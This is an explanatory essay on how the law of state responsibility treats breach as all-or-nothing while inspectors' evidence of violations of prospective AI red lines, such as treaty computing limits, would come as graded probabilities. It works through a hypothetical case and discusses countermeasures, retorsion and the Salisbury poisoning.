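# Yes-or-no determinations in the law of state responsibility and graded findings about AI prohibitions

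## State responsibility, AI red lines and findings stated in degrees

The law of state responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation, what it then owes, and what other states may do in response. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of independent legal experts, wrote its main text, the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or the Articles for short. Almost everything in the Articles depends on whether there is an internationally wrongful act, meaning conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. A state that commits such an act must repair the injury, and an injured state may take certain measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Conduct either meets this definition or does not, and these consequences follow only if it does.

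Evidence about AI systems would rarely give a yes-or-no answer. A large civil-society campaign wants governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by international agreement. Inspectors checking compliance with such a prohibition would often have to report something like "likely, with medium confidence". A government's legal adviser would then have to work out which responses that finding could support.

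### The Articles and their authority

The Commission worked on the subject, with long gaps, for almost half a century. *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* (Bodansky and Crook, 2002) traces the project to 1953, when the UN General Assembly invited the Commission to codify the law of state responsibility. The first special rapporteur (the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate), F. V. García-Amador of Cuba, started from the rules on how states must treat foreigners. His colleagues disagreed about that choice and never discussed his proposals in detail. In 1963 Roberto Ago of Italy proposed instead to leave aside what states' obligations are and codify only what follows when a state breaks one.

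Lawyers call the two layers primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do, and secondary rules set out what follows if it fails. For example, "No party shall train an AI system above this computing limit" would be a primary rule, while "A state that commits a wrongful act must make reparation" is a secondary one. Because the Articles consist of secondary rules, they would apply by default to an AI treaty, even though nobody had one in mind in 2001. The treaty's parties could displace them with special rules of their own, as Article 55 recognises.

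The Articles are not a treaty, so their force comes mostly from custom, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. The Commission adopted them in August 2001. That December the General Assembly commended them to governments, leaving open, as Bodansky and Crook report, whether to give them a more formal status. The Assembly commended them again in four resolutions up to 2013. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, was already citing the drafts in 1997, and in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia it treated central rules on attribution as custom.

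The Articles' authority is uneven. The rules on countermeasures have a weaker claim to be settled custom than the main rules on attribution, and Bodansky and Crook's symposium included an essay on how far they depart from earlier law. Another contributor, David Caron, worried that the text looks so much like a treaty that judges would apply it word for word, when they ought to treat each article as evidence of a rule and check the evidence. An adviser relying on the Articles needs to do the same check.

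### From breach to response

Under Article 2, a wrongful act requires both attribution and breach. Attribution means legally treating the conduct of a person, body or company as the conduct of a state. The conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry or an army, is attributed to the state. A private company's conduct is ordinarily its own and becomes the state's only in particular situations. Three of these matter most for AI developers. The company may be using governmental powers that the state's law gave it (Article 5). It may in fact be acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8). Or the state may later acknowledge and adopt the conduct as its own (Article 11).

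A state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. Under Article 13, the obligation must bind the state when the act occurs.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop the act if it is still going on and make full reparation for the injury it caused. Reparation can be restitution, which restores the earlier situation, compensation, which pays for damage that restitution leaves, or satisfaction, such as a formal apology, which covers what the other two cannot repair.

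Other states may also want to apply pressure. Suppose State A suspends its obligation under a trade agreement to admit State B's goods duty-free, in order to make B comply again with an AI treaty. This is a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would be unlawful if B's own wrongful act did not justify it. If A instead expels some of B's diplomats, that is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that requires no wrongful act by B. The difference matters when A is only fairly sure what B did, because a countermeasure is unlawful if B did nothing wrong.

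The burden of proof determines who must establish a fact, normally the state that alleges it. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before treating the fact as established. In civil cases, many national courts require that a claim be more likely true than not, and they require much stronger proof for a criminal conviction. The Articles set no standard of proof. They require that a wrongful act exist, but not that anyone first make a finding that it does.

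### AI red lines in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) did much to popularise the term "AI red line". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, which defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples cover both what people do with AI, such as delegating nuclear launch authority to it, and what AI systems do themselves, such as replicating without human authorisation. The campaign does not endorse a particular list.

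The organisers launched the call at the General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments for an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have backed it. The next steps listed in the call were more modest, with only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them expected by that date. With less than a month of 2026 left, states have no binding agreement on AI red lines.

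States have issued several declarations on AI. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a statement asking UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification (reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, proposes internal controls and external audits. It does not legally bind its signatories, as Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) points out.

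The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, was more detailed. The text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The signers commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to sharing information about serious incidents. The governments also recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. But the text does not forbid any particular use or behaviour, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A government that ignored the Paris Call would break a political promise, which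 is not a breach of an international obligation under the Articles.

Two weeks later, in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that cooperation meant agreeing on common methods "to evaluate and verify risks". The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a natural place to pursue the framework before his target date of November 2027. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

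The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have preferred understandings between themselves. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. A Euronews headline from the same week, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), makes a treaty with inspectors look less likely.

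Autonomous weapons have the longest diplomatic history of any candidate red line, but talks on them also fell short. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons ended on 21 November without launching treaty negotiations, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to elaborate "an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

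Some binding law on AI exists. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, leaves each party to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. The European Union's AI Act bans several practices, but only within the Union. Older treaties also apply, so a state that used AI to develop a biological weapon would breach the Biological Weapons Convention. But an adviser in December 2026 has no general AI red line to enforce, and under the rule on timing, a state's conduct today cannot breach a red line that binds it only later.

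### Why the evidence would come in degrees

To enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size, inspectors could look for buildings, power lines, cooling plant and records of chip sales, because training a very large model occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months. A state could try to hide a run by spreading it over several sites or renting computing power abroad. Mahmood writes, without citing a source, that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled American chips or from American chips used remotely. Even if the share were much smaller, any count that relied on sales records and visible buildings would be incomplete.

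The signs that inspectors find usually have more than one possible explanation. From outside, a data centre training one enormous model can look much like one answering customers' questions or training several smaller, lawful models. Heavy electricity use raises the probability of a forbidden training run but does not prove that one took place.

People may also disagree about what counts as crossing a red line on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog, describes a grey area between plainly acceptable and plainly unacceptable conduct. A ban on "power-seeking" is hard to apply, because it might or might not cover an AI system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. A ban on self-replication is easier to apply, since self-replication involves identifiable actions. The essay also concludes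 that developers probably cannot show that many current large language models will stay within a red line, partly because the models' inner workings are opaque.

That last point applies only partly to inspectors. A developer's assurance is a prediction about everything a system might do, while a finding of breach concerns something that has already happened. One good log file could settle the question, but the state or company under suspicion usually holds that file.

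The next question is whose act it was. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and their ties to governments vary. These may include defence contracts, state shareholdings or phone calls from an official to the chief executive. None of these ties shows by itself that the company carried out a given training run on the state's instructions or under its control. Inspectors might be nearly sure about the run but able to do little more than guess who ordered it.

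### Likelihood and confidence

A graded finding is a conclusion stated with a degree of likelihood or confidence. Other fields have standardised such language because readers attach very different numbers to a word like "probable". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, set out a scale in a 2010 guidance note for its authors. American intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, of 2015. The table pairs the nearest terms from the two scales and leaves out some intermediate IPCC terms.

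| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The American probability bands are adjacent, while the IPCC's overlap, so that anything "very likely" on the IPCC's scale is also "likely". An AI treaty that used the word "likely" without specifying the scale would risk disputes over its meaning.

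Both systems separate likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. The IPCC grades confidence by the quality and amount of the evidence and by how far experts agree. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is only 50 per cent, yet anyone who has examined the coin can state that figure with high confidence. Conversely, a single informant of unknown reliability might lead an analyst to put the likelihood of a forbidden training run at 75 per cent, with low confidence, and one site visit could move the estimate to 30 or 95 per cent. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two. The IPCC does combine them, in phrases such as "likely, with medium confidence".

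### The example case

In a hypothetical case, an agreement forbids its parties, including State A and State B, to train AI systems above a computing limit. Inspectors tell State A that there is an 85 per cent probability that a forbidden training run took place in State B and, if it did, a 75 per cent probability that it was State B's own act.

A wrongful act by State B needs both things to be true, so State A's adviser multiplies:

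0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375, or about 64 per cent.

The adviser could multiply the two figures because the inspectors gave the second, 75 per cent, on the assumption that the run happened. If they had estimated it without that assumption, the adviser could not simply have multiplied the two, because the same evidence, such as a ministry's bulk order of chips, might bear on both.

The other 36 per cent covers two legally different cases. There is about a 21 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.25) that somebody exceeded the limit on State B's territory but the act was not State B's, and a 15 per cent chance that no forbidden run took place. If the inspectors' probabilities are well calibrated, about 64 of every hundred reports like this one would concern a real breach by the accused state. If the agreement also obliged each party to prevent private runs, some of the cases in the 21 per cent might be breaches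 too.

The choice of scale can make the same evidence sound incriminating or inconclusive. On the American scale, 64 per cent is "likely". On the IPCC's, it falls within "about as likely as not", although an IPCC author could also write "more likely than not", which covers anything above 50 per cent.

All these figures are invented, and real inspectors might well refuse to give any. Courts seldom put numbers on their standards of proof, so State A's adviser cannot look up whether 64 per cent would be enough.

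## Where the Articles require a yes-or-no answer

State A's adviser has a figure of about 64 per cent, but the Articles have no provision for it. They have no intermediate category for an act that probably exists, and they leave it to others to decide how to establish whether an act exists.

### From Article 1 to Article 49

Under Article 1, every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its international responsibility. "Responsibility" here means the new legal relations that the act creates, such as a duty to repair on one side and a right to claim on the other. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2007) cites a 1938 judgment about phosphates in Morocco. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, held that responsibility arises "immediately as between the two States", so no procedure has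 to come between the act and the responsibility.

Article 2 sets the two conditions, attribution and breach, and the commentary allows no exception to either. Damage and intent to harm matter only if the primary rule requires them. State B could therefore breach a computing limit without causing harm or intending to.

Attribution can change over time, but on any given date conduct either is or is not attributable to the state. Militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, although it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It found that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the authorities had decided to continue it.

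When it is doubtful whether a state controlled private people, the state may also settle the question of attribution by later adopting their conduct. The International Law Commission discusses the Israelis who captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960. Israel's foreign minister called them volunteers and neither admitted nor denied that her government was involved. If State B's president announced that the forbidden training run was the government's own project, the inspectors' 75 per cent would rise to nearly 100. Merely praising the company would not have the same legal effect, because the state must make the conduct its own.

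Under Article 12, breach is determined by comparing what the state did with what the obligation required. The comparison is almost arithmetic for a numerical computing limit, but it takes judgement when the obligation only requires reasonable efforts. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether Italy had given a fair trial to a man it convicted in his absence. The court looked at what more Italy could have done to make his right effective. That is a question of degree, but the court's conclusion was simply that Italy had breached the convention. A treaty obliging State B to take "reasonable measures" against private training runs would work the same way.

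Even conduct that does not match the obligation may turn out not to be wrongful, because the Articles recognise six excuses, among them consent and necessity. Suppose State B admits the run but pleads necessity, on the ground that training the system was the only way to protect its power grid from an imminent cyberattack. The inspectors' figures do not cover this possibility. If the adviser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the plea is good, assuming that State B did carry out the run, the probability of a wrongful act falls:

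0.6375 × 0.9 = 0.57375, or about 57 per cent.

Articles 28 to 31 set out what follows from a wrongful act. Article 28 links the act to its consequences. Under Article 29 the original obligation continues, so State B cannot escape the computing limit by paying for having exceeded it. Article 30 requires a state to stop the act and, if circumstances require, to offer assurances that it will not happen again. The duty to stop applies only if the breach is continuing and the obligation is still in force. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but let them leave early. New Zealand asked an arbitral tribunal to send them back. The tribunal refused because the three years had run out by then, so France no longer had an obligation to keep them there. If State B's run ended last month, it has nothing to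 stop unless the agreement also forbids keeping or using the trained system.

According to the International Law Commission, the duty of full reparation in Article 31 arises automatically when a state commits a wrongful act and does not depend on any demand or protest. If State B carried out the run and so injured State A, it has owed reparation ever since, including during the months before any inspector arrived. State B owes nothing if it did not carry out the run, even if the evidence against it looks strong.

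Article 49 applies the same condition to countermeasures. An injured state may take them only against a state "which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act". The commentary calls this an objective standard. The target state must have committed the act, and a reasonable belief that it did is not enough, so the injured state acts at its own risk.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

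Much of the confusion about graded findings comes from running together four questions.

| Question | Kind of answer | Where the answer comes from | The example case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a breach occur? | Yes or no | A comparison of the facts with the obligation | Nobody outside State B knows |
| How sure is anyone? | A degree | The evidence | About 64 per cent |
| Who may decide? | A state, court or other body | Treaties, and otherwise each state for itself | Depends on the agreement |
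| How large is the remedy? | An amount or a measure | The injury and the gravity of the breach | Depends on what the run did to State A |

People confuse the first two questions because both are about the same event. The 64 per cent figure describes State A's knowledge. State B either committed the breach or did not, just as a coin hidden under a cup is either heads or tails. People may also confuse the second question with the fourth, since a government that is 64 per cent sure might consider claiming 64 per cent of its loss. Economists have arguments for and against such remedies, but the Articles do not provide for them.

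The third question, who may decide, is harder. In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over an air services agreement, the tribunal remarked that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". In a footnote, the International Law Commission rejects reading this as permission to act on any sincere belief, because the tribunal went on to hold that France had breached the agreement. The tribunal never decided that a mistaken belief would have been enough. Alcaide Fernández, in *Countermeasures*, draws a similar contrast between a state's "subjective" view that another has acted illegally and the "objective" existence of the illegal act. State A may therefore form its own view, but that view cannot make State B responsible.

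State B's view has no greater authority. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, so a licence from State B's own regulator would not make the run lawful under the agreement. National rulings can still be useful evidence. In *ELSI* (1989), a chamber of the International Court accepted that a local authority's description of an act may be "a valuable indication" of whether the act was arbitrary under international law.

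International organisations sometimes have to take a position on whether a state has breached an obligation. The organisation's founding treaty then determines the consequences, and the Articles do not affect that treaty. Similarly, the inspectors' report in the example case has whatever legal force the agreement gives it. If the inspectors' only task under the agreement is to inform the parties, they have given State A a probability without deciding whether a breach occurred.

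A few of the Articles make responsibility depend on what a state knows. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act (Article 16), directs and controls it in doing so (Article 17) or coerces it (Article 18) is responsible on that ground only if it knows the circumstances of the act. If State C, also a party, sold State B the chips for the forbidden run, State C's responsibility for helping would depend partly on whether it knew what they were for. No Article makes State B's responsibility depend on what its accuser knows or how confident the accuser is.

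### The supposed need for a finding

As worded, the Articles do not require a finding of breach before a state can claim reparation or take countermeasures, although people often assume they do. Article 49 refers to a state that "is responsible" rather than one that "has been found responsible".

In its commentary introducing the chapter on breach, the International Law Commission places questions of evidence and proof "entirely outside the scope of the articles". Introducing the chapter on excuses, it adds that the Articles do not deal with the burden of proof or the jurisdiction of courts either. Article 40, which covers the gravest breaches, contains no procedure for determining whether one has occurred, and the Commission thought it was not its job to create institutions for deciding individual cases.

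Directly after excluding the burden of proof, the commentary does indicate who must prove what, but not whether 64 per cent would be enough. It says that in a dispute between two states, the claimant in principle has to establish responsibility, and a state relying on an excuse has to justify it. Often only that state knows the relevant facts. State B would therefore have to establish its account of the power grid.

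The other passage is in Article 36 itself, which provides that compensation covers financially assessable damage, including loss of profits "insofar as it is established". This concerns how much State A lost, and it applies only if there was a wrongful act.

The Statute of the International Court does refer to proof of breach, allowing states to accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about "any fact which, if established, would constitute a breach". This wording distinguishes the existence of a fact from its establishment, which is part of a court's work. A court must make a finding before it can order State B to pay, but State B may already have owed the payment.

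Australia helped to administer Nauru until 1968, and decades later Nauru brought a claim against it over phosphate lands to the International Court of Justice. Australia objected that the claim was too late, but the Court let it go ahead. The International Law Commission uses the case to illustrate that a state can remain responsible for a breach after the obligation itself has ended. If Nauru was right about the facts, Australia had been responsible for more than twenty years, although no court had found that it was.

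The assumption is correct for some special regimes. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) needs authorisation from the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body before it can suspend trade concessions over another member's failure to comply with a ruling. The European Union treaties have their own enforcement system and exclude unilateral countermeasures between members. The parties to an AI agreement could adopt a similar rule. If they have not, an adviser who tells the minister that "the Articles require a finding" is wrong. The Articles require a breach, and nobody can yet be sure there was one.

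### Matters of degree in the Articles

The Articles leave some room for degrees. Under the commentary on Article 12, an act can breach an obligation even if it is "only partly contrary" to it. A training run that stays under the computing limit for three weeks and passes it in the fourth is a breach, although most of the run was lawful. How far the run exceeded the limit may affect what State B owes, but the breach occurs as soon as the total passes the limit.

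Under Article 39, the responsible state may owe less if the injured state, or a person on whose behalf it claims, contributed to the damage deliberately or by negligence. Suppose the system that State B trained goes on to disable hospitals in State A that had ignored repeated warnings to repair the weakness it exploited. A tribunal could lower the compensation according to how much the neglect contributed to the damage, but State B's act would be no less wrongful. The International Court reasoned similarly in *LaGrand*, a 2001 case about German nationals whom the United States had not told of their right to consular help. Germany had been slow to bring the case, and the Court indicated that it would have taken the delay into account if Germany had asked for compensation.

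Article 40 grades the seriousness of a breach. It covers gross or systematic failures to fulfil an obligation under a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot opt out of it even by treaty. Signs of seriousness include intent to violate the rule, the number of violations and the consequences for the victims. If a breach is serious in this sense, all other states must cooperate to end it by lawful means and must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful. The International Law Commission lists relatively few peremptory norms, among them the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture. A new computing limit between treaty partners would not be one of them, so Article 40 would not apply to the example case.

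The Commission had considered giving gravity a larger role. Earlier drafts contained a category of state crimes, which was among the most controversial elements the Commission later dropped, as Bodansky and Crook recount. In 2001 it also deleted a provision for damages reflecting the gravity of a serious breach.

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury, taking into account how grave the wrongful act was and which rights are at stake. Certainty is not among the listed factors. A state that is only 64 per cent sure of a breach has other good reasons to respond mildly, but even a mild countermeasure is unlawful if the target state is innocent. When there is a breach, the countermeasure must still be proportionate. In its 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, the International Court found that Hungary had breached its treaty with Czechoslovakia,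 but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate.

Among these provisions, the rule on assurances in Article 30 comes closest to grading a probability. States usually ask for assurances when they have reason to fear that restoring the earlier situation will not protect them, and the likelihood of another breach is plainly relevant to that fear. But the prediction comes after a wrongful act. Signs that State B is preparing a second run could strengthen a demand for guarantees only if there was a first run.

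### Why the condition is all or nothing

The Articles require a yes-or-no answer partly because a breach creates new duties, and State B needs to know whether it has them. If it never started the run, it has nothing to stop, even if the finding against it is 64 per cent. Lawyers once disagreed about what legal relations a breach creates. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti saw mainly a duty to repair, owed to the injured state. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen saw mainly a permission for the injured state to apply a sanction, which the wrongdoer could avoid by making reparation. The view that prevailed allows for both, along with other relations, all of which arise from a wrong that has actually occurred.

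Another reason countermeasures require a yes-or-no answer is that the trade agreement State A suspends is still binding. If State B committed no wrongful act, it has done nothing to lose its rights under that agreement. This view was accepted long before 2001. The International Law Commission records that at a codification conference in The Hague in 1930, every government that addressed the point considered a prior wrongful act indispensable for reprisals, the older name for such measures.

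Under the objective rule, a state's response is lawful only if the other state actually committed a breach, so at most one side of a dispute can be acting lawfully. The law could instead have excused a state that acted on a reasonable but mistaken belief, much as some national legal systems excuse people who honestly think they are under attack. But states are legally equal and often have no court above them, so a dispute could grow while both sides acted lawfully. Suppose State A reasonably believes that State B broke the AI agreement, and State B knows that it did not. Under a rule based on belief, State A could lawfully suspend the trade agreement, and State B, reasonably regarding the suspension as a wrong, could lawfully retaliate. Under the objective rule, the two states may not know which of them is acting lawfully, but a tribunal could later decide this regardless of how convinced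 each government was.

Under this rule, an injured state with good but incomplete evidence may have suffered a real breach and still hesitate to take countermeasures it has a right to take. The Commission also worried that countermeasures are open to abuse, and that inequality between states makes the abuse worse. If a sincere suspicion were enough to justify them, a powerful state could form or fake one more easily than a weak state could defend itself.

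The Articles also apply a single regime to every kind of breach. National legal systems commonly set different standards of proof for civil and criminal cases, but international responsibility has no such distinction. A standard of proof in the Articles would have had to cover everything from an unpaid debt to genocide, so leaving the matter to courts and treaties was easier to defend.

### The argument over compulsory settlement

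If the condition is objective, it seems odd to let the accusing state apply it first. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz of Italy, special rapporteur from the late 1980s until 1996, tried to reduce this problem. In 1992 he proposed requiring an injured state to exhaust the settlement procedures available to it before taking countermeasures. In 1993 he also proposed letting either side take a dispute over countermeasures to conciliation and, if that failed, to arbitration.

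The Commission adopted only part of this. Its complete draft of 1996 required states to negotiate before taking countermeasures, except for urgent interim measures, and allowed a state targeted by countermeasures to take the dispute to arbitration. So even that draft did not generally require an outside ruling before a state could act. Awkwardly, it also gave the state accused of the original wrong a right to arbitration without giving its accuser an equivalent right.

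By 2001 the members of the International Law Commission disagreed about whether to keep any of these provisions on settling disputes. The Commission reports that some wanted a compulsory mechanism at least for countermeasures, because states might abuse them. Others replied that states already had many ways of settling disputes and that another system would overlap with them. They also relied on Article 33 of the UN Charter, which requires states to seek a peaceful solution but lets them choose the means. A general duty to go to court over state responsibility would have removed that choice. It would also have applied very widely, since almost any dispute about a broken obligation is a dispute about responsibility. A middle group suggested a general clause modelled on Article 33.

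The Commission omitted provisions on dispute settlement from the Articles. It drew the General Assembly's attention to the 1996 provisions as one possible model and left the Assembly to consider whether to include such provisions if it ever decided to turn the Articles into a convention. The Commission also simplified the conditions for countermeasures, removing the separate category of provisional measures and bringing the text closer to the decisions in the air services and Danube cases.

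This history is the best evidence that the Articles do not require a prior finding. The drafters argued for years about proposals for outside control and chose not to adopt them. Some limits survived. Under Article 50, a state taking countermeasures must still follow any settlement procedure that already applies between it and the other state. Under Article 52, it must suspend the countermeasures once the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, provided the other state cooperates in good faith. Neither rule gives State A access to a court it could not already use. If the AI agreement has no disputes clause and no other treaty supplies one, State A can insist that State B carried out the run, State B can deny it, and nobody has the authority to settle the question.

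## Responses open to a state while a breach is only probable

State A can respond lawfully in several ways even if nobody can establish whether State B carried out the run. Many of the measures governments use to press each other are lawful even if the other state has done nothing wrongful, so they are lawful whether the probability of a breach is 64 or 99 per cent. The probability still matters to the minister, who has to decide whether a step is worth its drawbacks.

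### Questions, inspections and protests

State A can start by asking State B for an explanation. Under general international law, State B doesn't have to answer unless a treaty requires it to. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires a party asked to clear up a doubt about its compliance to supply the information within ten days. If the AI agreement had a similar clause, State B's failure to reply would itself be a breach, which State A could prove by showing that the deadline had passed without an answer.

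Without such a clause, silence is only evidence, and its weight depends on how often an innocent state would also keep quiet. Suppose State B would refuse to answer 60 per cent of the time if it carried out the run and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. A refusal then triples State A's odds from about 1.76 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1, which raises the probability of a breach from 64 to 84 per cent. But governments have other reasons to keep data centres secret. If an innocent State B would refuse half the time, the refusal raises the probability only to 68 per cent.

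State A could learn more from an inspection, although perhaps only about the run. If inspectors proved that the run took place but learned nothing new about who ordered it, the figure would rise only from 64 to 75 per cent. If they proved that no run took place, the figure would fall to zero.

The legal basis for an inspection is State B's consent, given either at the time or in advance by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory to resolve questions about *possible* non-compliance, so the requesting state need not assert a breach. The Convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No state used this right in the Convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments find it hard even to request an inspection.

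State A may not send inspectors in uninvited. After mines damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel in 1946, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania was responsible for the explosions, but also that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

A protest puts State A's legal position on record. Under Article 45 of the Articles, a state can lose a claim by acquiescing in its lapse, and a protest helps to prevent that. State A can make the protest conditional by stating that, if the inspectors are right, the run was contrary to the agreement, and that State A reserves its rights.

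A conditional protest may be too weak if State A later wants to go to court, because many treaties give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction only over a "dispute". In a diplomatic note in October 2019, The Gambia told Myanmar that its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, was an ongoing breach of the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia sued a month later. In its 2020 order in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, the Court took the silence as a further sign that a dispute existed, given how grave the allegations were, but did not treat it as proof of genocide. State A might need to say, as The Gambia did, that it understands State B to be in breach, which a government can claim in good faith without being certain.

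In 2015 a UN group of government experts on cyber security agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. The recommendation is not binding, but an adviser who puts the probability of a breach at 64 per cent should expect other governments to ask for the evidence if the state makes a public accusation.

### Retorsion

If questions and protests achieve nothing, State A can turn to retorsion. Several governments have discussed it in statements about cyber operations, which raise much the same problem of uncertain authorship. Norway said in 2021 that retorsion is available "regardless of whether international law has been violated", in a statement reproduced by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre. The Netherlands said in 2019 that retorsion is always available because it is a lawful exercise of sovereign powers.

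Expelling diplomats is the standard example of retorsion because its legal basis is clear. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows a state to declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time, without explaining why. The International Law Commission also mentions embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. State A might end a joint research programme with State B's laboratories, refuse visas to their engineers or stop licensing exports of advanced chips. Norway also counts publicly naming the state responsible for an operation as retorsion.

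State A may withhold only what it does not owe State B. An embargo is lawful if no treaty protects the trade, but most states have made extensive trade commitments to each other. WTO members, for instance, generally may not ban exports to one another, although there are exceptions, including one for security. State A would therefore need to check a ban on chip exports against each agreement between the two states. *State Responsibility for Targeted Sanctions* explains that sanctions in general need no legal justification if they break no obligation, but must otherwise qualify as countermeasures.

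Lawyers also disagree about whether retorsion has to be proportionate. Oxford University Press, in teaching notes for an international law textbook, calls the arguments for such extra conditions controversial. If it does not have to be, State A may choose a response as mild or as severe as it likes. It may therefore match the response to the evidence, though no rule requires this, for example by expelling two diplomats if a breach is 64 per cent likely and twenty if it is 95 per cent likely.

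Retorsion also places the risk of error mostly on the target. If State B turns out to be innocent, it has no legal claim for the aid it lost or the expulsion of its diplomats. Its practical remedy is to expel some of State A's diplomats in return. Retorsion can impose consequences for a suspected breach and draw other governments into the dispute, but it gives State A no right to compensation.

### The Salisbury poisoning

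On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Eight days later Prime Minister Theresa May told the House of Commons that it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. Government scientists had identified the nerve agent as a Novichok, a type developed by Russia. May also cited Russia's record of assassinations and its view of some defectors as legitimate targets.

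May saw two plausible explanations for the attack: the Russian state had carried it out, or it had lost control of its nerve agent. She gave Russia until the end of the next day to say which was right. Without a credible answer, she said, Britain would conclude that the attack was an unlawful use of force by the Russian state. Her two explanations correspond roughly to the possibilities in the example case if the run took place, which are that the state carried it out or that somebody else did.

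Russia gave no such answer. On 14 March she told the Commons that there was no alternative to concluding that Russia was culpable. Her statement reported no new laboratory result. Her position had changed because Russia had responded with what she called sarcasm and contempt, and had not explained how it might have lost control of the agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Russia might well have reacted with contempt even if it had lost control of the agent. Russia denied involvement and complained that Britain had ignored the ten-day procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

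The lawfulness of Britain's response hardly depended on whether May's conclusion was right. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats whom it had identified as undeclared intelligence officers, suspended high-level contacts and withdrew an invitation to the Russian foreign minister. These acts of retorsion would have been just as lawful on 12 March, when the government was still calling Russian responsibility "highly likely". May also promised to freeze Russian state assets where there was evidence that they might be used to threaten people or property in Britain, which could raise harder legal questions.

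Some of Britain's allies used less categorical wording than Britain did. On 22 March the European Council, the leaders of the EU's member states, agreed that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible and that there was no plausible alternative explanation. More than twenty countries then expelled over a hundred Russian diplomats in total, and many of those countries relied on a finding stated as a likelihood. Russia expelled diplomats in return.

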